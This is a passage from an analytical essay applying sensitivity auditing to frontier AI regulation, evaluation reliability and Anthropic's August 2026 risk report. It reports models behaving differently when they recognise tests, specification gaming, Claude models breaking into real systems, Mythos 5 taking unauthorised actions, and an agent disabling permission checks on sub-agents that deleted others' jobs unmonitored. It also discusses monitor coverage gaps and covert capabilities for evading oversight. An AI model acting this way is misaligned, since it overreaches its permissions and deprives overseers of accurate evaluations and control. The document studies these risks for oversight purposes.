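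Developers must also publish a way to contact them, but the law doesn't require them to reply. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which isn't much for companies of this size.

Because the law makes companies follow their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding commitments for models the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

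Internal use matters because a developer may keep its most capable model to itself for months. Anthropic's staff were already using its unreleased Model 2 heavily when the August report appeared. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the office can read them but other outsiders can't contest them. The EU ties its Model Report to a model's release on the European market, so a developer may not have to write one for a model it never sells.

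New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law, with similar thresholds, public frameworks and summaries. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California when nobody is in immediate danger. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, of up to $3 million.

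Like California's law, it doesn't require developers to list their assumptions, report uncertainty, hire outside evaluators or answer critics. The main difference is a new office in the state's financial regulator, which will collect information about who owns the developers and can make further rules. The office could ask for more evidence about uncertainty without a new law, though it might face a court challenge over the extent of its powers.

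The table compares these duties with the seven rules of the sensitivity audit. The EU column includes the code of practice. New York's duties apply from 2027.

| Rule of the audit | EU AI Act and code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check against rhetorical use of mathematics | Partly covered: outside evaluators must normally be independent, but the developer needn't explain what it stands to gain | Mostly absent: developers say how far outsiders took part, and New York collects ownership details |
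| 2. Hunt for assumptions | Partly covered: developers explain assumptions about how people will use the model, without ranking them | Absent |
| 3. Detect garbage in, garbage out | Partly covered: rigorous tests, sample results and a safety margin | Mostly absent: a ban on misleading statements, but no duty to report uncertainty |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions first | Partly covered: developers say what would undermine their justification | Absent |
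| 5. Aim for transparency | Partly covered: a full report for the AI Office, and sometimes a public summary | Partly covered: public frameworks and summaries, with redactions |
| 6. Do the right sums | Partly covered: developers must consider a set list of severe risks and look for others, but affected people have no guaranteed say | Partly covered: the law defines which catastrophes count, and affected people have no say |
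| 7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together | Absent | Absent |

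## How much AI test results depend on the way the test is done

None of these laws requires a developer to vary its uncertain inputs together. That omission matters only if varying them would change the results. An evaluation usually produces one number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model carries out. To get that number, the evaluator has to choose the wording of the prompt, the tools and effort allowed, the number of attempts, the sample of tasks, the grader and the scoring rule. An auditor can treat each choice as an uncertain input, like the number of bus passengers.

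As Cyberey and colleagues note, researchers had shown by 2024 that rewording a prompt could change a model's answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also measured the effect of the other choices. Some found effects much larger than the differences between models that people use these tests to detect.

### The grader

Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers, because there are too many for people to read. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers 12 times, with different instructions each time but the same definition of harm.

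The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the grader labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers never changed. Most of this variation came from trivial differences in how the grader's instruction was worded. Switching between three versions meant to be equivalent could move the result by 20 percentage points.

The effect was uneven. GPT-4.1's result moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 sets of instructions. In the middle of the ranking, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places depending on the wording. (Claude was also grading its own answers, which a stricter design would have avoided.)

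The type of request mattered even more. For copyright requests, the share of answers marked harmful moved by 39.6 points. These requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could shift the overall result by almost ten points. Results for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points, which is more reassuring about catastrophic risks. But the grader marked an average of only 5.5% of those answers as harmful, so 4.3 points is a large change in proportion. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the grader's, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions were best.

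Changing the instructions often affects scores more than rankings. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares grading prompts for research-level mathematics. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the order of the solutions stayed much the same, with correlations above 0.9. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changed models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons on a question-answering test, though it never changed their order on a dialogue test.

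A customer choosing between two models may only need to know which one scores higher, but a developer who claims that a risk is below some threshold needs the score itself to be accurate.

Graders can also be accurate overall and still differ on the cases that matter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that graders were right 96.5% of the time on average in a classification task, but switching to another grader changed the study's measure of leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety testing. Different graders agreed almost perfectly about how often models refused harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990. The correlation was only 0.356 for how often models complied with harmful requests in borderline cases. A safety claim is more likely to depend on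 how models respond to harmful requests.

Testing each choice separately can miss effects that come from combinations of choices. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the grader, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between the two. The strategy's effect depended so much on the grader that an analyst who varied the strategy with a single grader could easily get an unrepresentative answer.

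Adding more graders helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders made so many of the same mistakes that they were only about as useful as two independent graders.

### Tools, attempts and tasks

When an AI model browses the web or repairs software, it works through a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, carries out its commands and determines when the run ends. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. Researchers often present a gain of two to four points over another model as a meaningful advance.

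*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects by splitting up the variance, much as a global sensitivity analysis does. It used about 30,000 recorded attempts at tasks from 22 tests. Its measure of reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects the differences the tester wants to measure.

In the nine tests studied most closely, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems (a model together with its scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. A test can therefore be very good at comparing complete systems and poor at comparing the models inside them. This matters for safety because a criminal who gets access to a model can build a different scaffold.

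Adding more tasks, the usual remedy, barely helps. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. For one web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine tests would raise reliability much more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. In every test, the models' absolute scores were less reliable than their rankings.

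These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine tests had only two or three scaffolds. On the web-browsing test, agreement between scaffolds could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, although the amount of text the model processed per solved task varied up to 40-fold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models explained 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds explained 0.3%. But one of the three models still did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others.

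The size of the effect probably depends on the model and test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, scaffold and test, and the best scaffold for Claude, GPT and two other model families changed from one test to another. An auditor therefore can't use a figure from another study and has to try several scaffolds on the test in question.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often when allowed to reason for longer, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. A developer who tests for cheating with short reasoning may therefore underestimate how often customers will see it when the model reasons for longer.

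Some of the variation in scores is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267 on a set of 15 customer-service tasks, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated a test of another model with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Anyone who tested each scaffold setting only once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the scaffold.

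The number of attempts and the scoring rule can matter even more when one success is enough to do harm. Suppose a model breaks into a computer on 5% of its attempts. If the tester gives it one attempt at each of many similar computers, it will score about 5%. If the tester allows 50 independent attempts at each computer and counts one success as a pass, it will score about 92%. The first score fairly describes a single attempt, but the second is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

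The choice of tasks can also change the result. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes drawing 1,000 questions for a test in four different ways, 100 times each. The method changed the scores, the rankings and sometimes the model a user would pick.

### When a model recognises the test

An auditor could vary all these choices together and still be misled if the AI model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Every version of the test would then have the same error, as every run of the Yucca Mountain model may have.

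Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

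The ratings themselves varied with which AI model had produced the records of real use. This explained about 11% of the variance, and ideally it would explain none. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they didn't find out how often a model notices a test without prompting or acts on what it notices.

Some experiments suggest that models act differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes changing models' internal activity to raise or lower this awareness. Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks about twice as often when it was less aware, so an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. QwQ, however, complied more when it was more aware, perhaps because it assumed that nothing was real.

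*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, discusses a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company weakened the model's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that eight open models barely changed their answers when a remark that they were being tested was inserted partway through their written reasoning.

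*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one Qwen model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the test to be about its abilities rather than its limits. A study that averaged the two cases could find very little effect.

Models may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a seven-point difference in its coding style remained. In a smaller model, 65 points remained. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an auditor can't rule it out by searching the reasoning for the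 word "test".

*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. That was probably the right decision, and a law that requires outside assessments should allow evaluators to decline for this reason.

### An early audit of hiring software

Before the recent studies, outsiders were already testing commercial AI this way through ordinary paid access. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two services that estimate job applicants' personalities from their résumés or online profiles. The team changed details that shouldn't affect the personality scores, such as the file format, and checked whether the scores changed.

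The researchers used material from 94 graduate students at New York University. They wanted a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores, a standard threshold for tests that affect individuals.

Crystal's scores were not consistent enough when the team submitted the same résumés as plain text instead of PDFs. The correlation between the two sets of "dominance" scores was 0.82, and a few people's "steadiness" scores roughly doubled or halved. Correlations between scores from résumés and scores from LinkedIn profiles, which the company treated as interchangeable, ranged from 0.23 to 0.53.

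Humantic AI's scores changed little when the file format changed. But when the team added a LinkedIn link to the résumés, the correlation between the new and original scores fell as low as 0.08 for one trait. The team ran the two versions about four months apart, so a software update may explain some of the change. It probably doesn't explain most of the change, because identical résumés scored a month apart gave correlations above 0.96.

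The subscriptions cost about $3,000. Within a week, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to cooperate. Rhea and colleagues refused in order to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and design decisions. They could show that the scores were unstable but only partly explain why. Most of the students were studying technical subjects, so the figures might differ for other applicants.

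Passing such an audit wouldn't prove much, since a program that gave everybody the same score would pass and still be useless. Failing is more informative, because an employer can't sensibly reject someone over a score that depends on the file format.

### Changing a concept inside the model

Rhea and colleagues had cited sensitivity auditing as one of their influences. Cyberey and colleagues adapted their framework four years later, along with another one, and used the term for their own method. It has six steps, which are easiest to follow with their example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applicants:

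1. Describe the setting, including what information the model receives, what it must decide and who will use the answer.
2. State a requirement, such as that gender must not affect the decision.
3. Write test cases, in this instance by turning applicants' records into ordinary sentences.
4. Find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to gender, using a separate set of texts.
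5. Push the activity along that direction by different amounts and record the model's decisions.
6. Measure how much the decisions change and compare this with a limit.

An ordinary input test would change "male" to "female" in the text. This can miss a lot, because a model may also associate gender with names, jobs or ways of writing. In step 5, the auditors remove explicit mentions of gender from the text and cancel any gender signal left in the model's activity. They then add a measured amount of "masculine" or "feminine" signal without changing the applicant's income or credit history.

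Cyberey and colleagues tried this on six small open models and four simulated decisions. The models assessed 1,000 real German loan applicants, judged university applicants and answered medical exam questions about patients. They also decided whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, written in either African American or mainstream English.

When the auditors changed the stated gender in the loan applications, the rate at which Llama 3.1 predicted bad credit moved by less than one percentage point, but when they changed gender inside the model, it moved by about five points, to the disadvantage of men. In the court task, changing the dialect altered the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, by about three points, but changing race inside the model altered it by about 20. For admissions and medicine, both methods found little bias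 in most models, which suggests that the internal method doesn't always find bias.

The auditors then checked the loan result with an input test that used first names instead of stated genders. Names given almost exclusively to one sex produced a difference of about four points. This is good evidence that the bias was real, but it also means a better input test could have found most of it.

The 20-point result is much less secure. When the auditors used different texts to find the direction for race, the effect fell to under five points. When they used an ordinary input test but stated the defendant's race outright, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants almost 15 points *less* often. The input tests therefore gave contradictory results rather than showing "little bias". The internal measurements showed bias in the same direction, but its size varied, so an auditor who reported only the 20 points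 would give a false impression of precision.

Pushing on one concept could also disturb others. To check this, the auditors calculated first-order sensitivity indices for details such as credit history. The indices changed by no more than 0.01, so the model still gave those details about the same weight.

This audit covers less than the original seven rules. It is strongest on rule 4, finding what the result is sensitive to. The first two steps cover a little of rules 2 and 6, because the auditors have to write down how people will use the model and what it should do. But the auditors don't ask whether the bank should be using a language model at all, and applicants have no say in the requirements. No step checks for understated uncertainty (rule 3) or specifies what the developer should publish (rule 5). The method also changes only one concept at a time, so it could miss a bias that affects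 only, say, older women, which is the kind of gap rule 7 was meant to prevent.

### What access each check needs

Much of this work needs no special access, and some of it doesn't even need the model.

| Check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Change the prompt, scaffold, effort, tasks or number of attempts | Ordinary paid access |
| See whether the model can tell tests from real use | Ordinary paid access and records of real use |
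| Change the grader or scoring rule | Saved answers from the original test |
| Repeat the developer's own evaluation with variations | Access to the same version of the model, with the developer's tasks, scaffold and grading instructions |
| Change a concept such as gender inside the model | The model's internals |
| Suppress test recognition and see whether behaviour changes | The model's internals |

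Ordinary access doesn't cover a model that the company hasn't released, and a company can cut off a customer it suspects of running an audit. Humantic AI spotted its auditors within a week.

Access to a model's internals matters most when the model may recognize that it is being tested. With loan applications, outsiders could find much of the hidden bias by choosing better names. Writing a better prompt is harder when the model may be treating every unusual prompt as a test. Researchers can change the internals of open models themselves, but for a closed model the developer has to run the experiment or give someone else access.

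Regrading requires the fewest resources of any check in the table. Zhang's 12 sets of verdicts came from a single set of answers, so an outsider could also regrade a developer's saved answers without access to the model.

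## Auditing a safety claim: a worked example

A developer makes a safety claim by combining test results into a verdict. That step can go wrong even if every number used looks reasonable, as an invented example shows.

### Three numbers and a limit

Suppose a developer sells access to an AI model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer claims that misuse of the model will cause 0.01 serious incidents a year, or one every hundred years. The legal limit is 0.05, or one every twenty years. The developer, the numbers and the limit are all made up. The claim rests on this formula:

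R = N × s × u

The expected number of serious incidents a year is R = N × s × u, where N is the number of attempts at misuse a year, s is the share that get past the safeguards, and u is the chance that one of those does serious harm. The developer's best guesses are 100 attempts, 1% and 1%, so R = 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

Suppose each input could be anywhere from a quarter of its best guess to four times that guess. N could then range from 25 to 400, and s and u could each range from 0.25% to 4%. Each input is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be between two and four times the best guess as between a quarter and a half of it.

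The developer runs a one-at-a-time test. Multiplying any one input by four raises R to 0.04, which is still below the limit. The developer can truthfully report that its claim held in every test.

But if all three inputs are 1.71 times their best guesses, R reaches the limit, because 1.71 × 1.71 × 1.71 = 5. All three values are well inside their ranges. In the worst case, R is 400 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.64, or about two serious incidents every three years.

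An analyst would normally run a simulation to find out how often R exceeds the limit, but this example is simple enough to solve exactly. Write each input as its best guess multiplied by 4^x, where x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Then:

R = 0.01 × 4^(x1 + x2 + x3)

R exceeds 0.05 when the three x's add up to more than 1.161, because 4^1.161 = 5. The possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 2 and a volume of 8. The combinations that break the limit fill a pyramid in a corner that a one-at-a-time test never reaches. The pyramid's edges along the cube are 3 − 1.161 = 1.839 long, so its volume is 1.839³ / 6 = 1.04, or 13% of the cube.

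The average value of 4^x is (4 − 1/4) / (2 ln 4) = 1.353, so the average of R is 0.01 × 1.353³, or about 0.025. This is two and a half times the developer's figure, even though the best guesses are unchanged. R can be as much as 0.63 above the developer's figure but never more than 0.01 below it, so the high values pull the average up.

Whether the claim passes now depends on how the law defines the limit. If the law limits the average value of R, the claim passes, because the average is 0.025. If the law requires 95% confidence that R is below 0.05, the claim fails, because there is a 13% chance that R is above that.

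### The input nobody has measured

The developer can measure s by paying testers to attack the safeguards thousands of times. It can estimate N from its logs, though it will miss attempts it didn't recognise. It has much less evidence for u, because nobody has counted how many of the people who get past the safeguards go on to cause a disaster. Any estimate of u is therefore a guess, and a range from a quarter of that guess to four times it is probably too narrow.

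If u could be up to ten times higher or lower, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 19%. The cube becomes a box with sides of 2, 2 and 3.32 and a volume of 13.29. The pyramid's edges are now 2.5 long, but two small pyramids with edges of 0.5 stick out of the box and have to be subtracted. The volume left inside the box is (2.5³ − 2 × 0.5³) / 6 = 2.56, which is 19% of the box. The average of R rises to 0.039.

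This time a one-at-a-time test would also have revealed the problem, since multiplying u by ten gives an R of 0.1. This gives the developer a reason to insist that u can't be more than five times the developer's best guess.

The logarithm of R is the sum of the logarithms of the three inputs, so the inputs don't interact, and each one's share of the variance depends on the square of its logarithmic range. That square is 1 for u, which varies by a factor of 10, and 0.602² = 0.362 for N and s, which each vary by a factor of 4. So u accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.362 + 0.362) = 58% of the variance, and N and s account for 21% each.

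A developer could make u look less important by analysing R itself instead of its logarithm. The first-order index of u is then 28%, because nearly half of the variance comes from inputs acting together. The total index of u, which includes those joint effects, is 69%. All of these figures are correct, and u ranks first on every measure, but a reader who saw only the 28% might not think u worth investigating.

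Investigating u could lower or raise the estimated chance of exceeding the limit. The estimate would fall from 19% to 9% if a study showed that u was exactly 1%, and rise to 33% if it showed that u was 3%.

### One fault that defeats every safeguard

All of these calculations take s as a single number, but the developer had to derive it. Suppose the developer has two filters, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If the filters fail independently, 10% of 10% of attempts get past both, which gives the 1% in the formula. If the same trick beats both filters, 10% of attempts get through, and R is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, twice the limit.

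A single fault could also switch both filters off. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a fault in any year, and that it then lasts all year. The average share of attempts that get through is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so R is about 0.06, even with every other input at its best guess. Adding a third filter that stops 90% of attempts would cut R by 90% if that filter kept working during the fault. If the fault switches it off too, R only falls to 0.051, which is still over the limit.

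Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the people who are more likely to get past the safeguards are more likely to do serious harm. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attempts come from experts, who get past the safeguards 10% of the time and then do serious harm 10% of the time. The other 90 come from amateurs, who never get through and couldn't do serious harm if they did. Averaged over all 100 attempts, s and u are both 1%, so the formula gives 0.01. The true figure is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. To get this right, the developer has to estimate u from the people who are able to get through.

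Real safeguards have failed together. The most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was an eleven-month gap in its filters. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the filters for contractors also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so it would have been wrong to count the filters and the records as two separate protections. About 50,000 people had access during that time. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

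Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, all from the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are much weaker evidence about how often such break-ins happen than four unrelated incidents would be.

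### Anthropic's formula

In the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic multiplies three factors in much the same way, but it uses words such as "low" instead of numbers. The section covers Claude Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use, and the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations cause despite its safeguards. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it was unethical or illegal. A computation can be misaligned even if the model shows no outward sign of it.

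The total has three parts. The first is harm from naturally arising misalignment through any of eight routes. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it, plant weaknesses in code, or poison a later model's training data. It could also escape, run secretly inside the company, undermine other AI developers, or distort government decisions. The second part is harm from natural misalignment through any other route, which Claim 7 covers. The third is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds in, which Claim 8 covers.

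Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight routes according to whether it has reason to think the misalignment exists. If it has none, it asks whether the misalignment would be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing in too few for tests to find it reliably. For each kind:

Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

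| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

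None of the eight claims includes a rating of the expected harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. That harm could be enormous, so the low rating for this row depends on the other two factors.

Those two factors aren't independent. If pervasive misalignment exists undetected, Anthropic's tests have already missed it. Mowshowitz therefore doubts Claim 6, that the company would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm anyway. People who multiply probabilities often forget that each step can become more likely once earlier ones have happened, an error known as the multiple stages fallacy. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that a disagreement about this fallacy explained why their estimate differed so much from the report's.

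The assumption that matters most is Claim 1, which is not a factor in the formula. It is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around Anthropic's oversight without the company noticing. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic has looked for serious misalignment and hasn't found any. As in the pilot report, a model that could hide its misalignment would therefore weaken several claims at once.

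We can illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 0.1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm, which multiply to 0.0003. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 5% and 90%, which multiply to 0.045. Even if there is only a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the average is 0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0048, or 16 times the 0.0003 for a model that can't hide. The case in which Claim 1 is false contributes 94% of that average.

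Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. It also lists stronger covert capabilities first among the section's limitations.

### Seven questions for the August report

Lo Piano and colleagues apply the seven rules to each of their cases. An outsider can do the same with a safety claim by turning each rule into a question.

*Who is making the argument, and is it more elaborate than the evidence justifies?* Anthropic develops and sells AI models, and the report includes a section on the benefits of its doing so. Readers can also see that the formula contains no numbers. Mowshowitz calls its main steps accounting identities, which are true by definition but hard to use when nobody can measure the parts. The formula is still useful, because the missing rating in the table would be harder to notice in 50 pages of prose, but it makes the verdict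 look more exact than its wording justifies. An outsider would need access to private information to find out who could overrule the verdict and whether any commercial plans depended on it.

*What does the claim take for granted?* Much of the answer is in the Anthropic report's table of contents. The company gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and the training methods used for the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

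The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the four arguments supports on its own. That can be reasonable, just as two witnesses can be more convincing than one, but only if the arguments don't share a weakness. The arguments from earlier models and from alignment tests both work only if Anthropic would have noticed a serious problem, so both depend on Claim 1. An outsider would need details of the experiments and the training to judge the other two, which Mowshowitz also finds hard to evaluate from outside.

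*Has anyone understated or exaggerated the uncertainty?* A total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total must be at least "low", as Mowshowitz points out. Anthropic nevertheless presented its move from "very low" to "low" as extra caution in response to greater uncertainty. Perhaps "low" in Claim 8 means "low or less", but then the rating is too vague to add to others. Only someone with private access could find out whether the employees who rated each claim had wider ranges in mind than the published words suggest.

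*Which assumptions could overturn the verdict?* Besides Claim 1, a good candidate is the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model in time. For reversible harm, this argument has four steps: the model would probably need many attempts, many of these would take place where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would detect at least one, and the company would then prevent the harm. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 66%.

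An outsider can test part of this chain using the published monitoring rates. One monitor checks 25% of the higher-impact actions that models take through common coding tools. If it picks actions at random, 11 bad actions are enough for a 95% chance that it checks at least one of them. The same monitor checks only 0.2% of a broader category of internal traffic, where the same chance would take about 1,500 bad actions. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating happened in this second category. Other monitoring may cover some of the same traffic, so the true odds could be better, but a monitor may also check a bad action and not recognise it as bad.

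In another case that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Monitoring did not cover any of this activity, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

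Outsiders can see a lot, including embarrassing incidents that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, but they can rerun very little. Anthropic left out the simple ways to disable its monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data, which seems sensible. It lists ten measures that protect its models from theft but redacts the caveats on six without saying which, so readers can't tell whether those caveats are trivial. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, which suggests that private access is worth having.

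*Are these the right harms to count?* Readers can debate this without private access. Anthropic's definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work by a model, however much damage they do. Anthropic also has no separate chapter on cyberattacks, even though cyber incidents led to the higher rating. Mowshowitz objects that the known incidents at OpenAI mostly involved agents causing harm incidentally while pursuing something else. A company has to limit which harms it counts, and a narrow definition makes a claim easier to test. But "low" then describes only the risk of a few kinds of catastrophe, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the models are safe in general.

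The public text gives no ranges for the terms in the formula, so readers can't work out what happens when all the uncertain inputs vary together. An auditor with private access could ask several employees for a separate range for each term and then run the calculation. The auditor would also have to ask how each term changes if Claim 1 is false, to avoid repeating the mistake of treating the terms as independent.

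Even then, the ranges might be very wide. METR saw Anthropic's private evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

### Where the comparison with policy models breaks down

Some of Anthropic's claims have no inputs that an auditor could change and rerun, as a council can with its bus spreadsheet. Claim 7, for instance, is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so the eight routes are enough. An auditor can't randomly sample routes that nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz similarly complains that a developer's defences against eight listed dangers are weak evidence of its defences against an unlisted one, because it designed them with the list in mind.

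A bank can compare its forecasts with how many borrowers default, but catastrophes are too rare for a similar check. If serious incidents happened randomly at an average rate of 0.05 a year, there would be a 5% chance of 60 years without one. The developer in the invented example would therefore need 60 years without a serious incident to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that it was within the limit of 0.05. It would need 300 years to support its own figure of 0.01 with the same confidence.

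Lesser incidents are more common and can give some warning. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. But the institute had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately provided internet access. To turn this result into a yearly rate of catastrophes in ordinary use, an analyst would have to guess how often those conditions arise and how often such an action would end in disaster. The second guess has the same problem as u.

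Guessed ranges can largely determine the answer. In the invented example, the chance of exceeding the limit is under 1% if every input is uncertain by a factor of 2, 13% if the factor is 4, and 25% if it is 10. Policy models have the same problem, as the bus company and the taxi firm showed, but in that case the council could settle the matter with a passenger survey.

An auditor could find respectable support for very different inputs to Anthropic's formula, because specialists disagree about which part of it deserves most attention. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) asks whether most of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals or from systems that only rarely do. RohanS thinks the risk exceeds 10% even if systems misbehave in only a tiny minority of situations, but sees about a 20% chance of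 changing that view within six months. In reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt says, without much confidence, that consistent bad goals account for most of the risk.

AI systems also change faster than most of the things policy models describe. In its February report, Anthropic expected to publish a new risk report every three to six months. Its August report, published on the 14th, covered its models as of 15 July. By the end of that month, Anthropic had changed some of its security and training practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

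The evidence also changed. Before the August report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It then discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, and found the fourth break-in among them. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's review of the report's section on automated research was published on 5 November and covered the models as of 113 days earlier.

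An out-of-date audit can still be useful, because some assumptions last longer than others. The list of eight routes might stay accurate for years, and an auditor could recheck only the assumptions that a change has affected. But Claim 1 is probably among the first to become outdated, since a more capable model is likely to be better at hiding things.

### Ranking the assumptions without numbers

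A defender of the audit can reply that most of these problems concern the arithmetic. Assumption hunting doesn't require an equation, an accident record or agreed ranges. The Dutch power-line workshop, for example, relied mainly on its participants' judgement.

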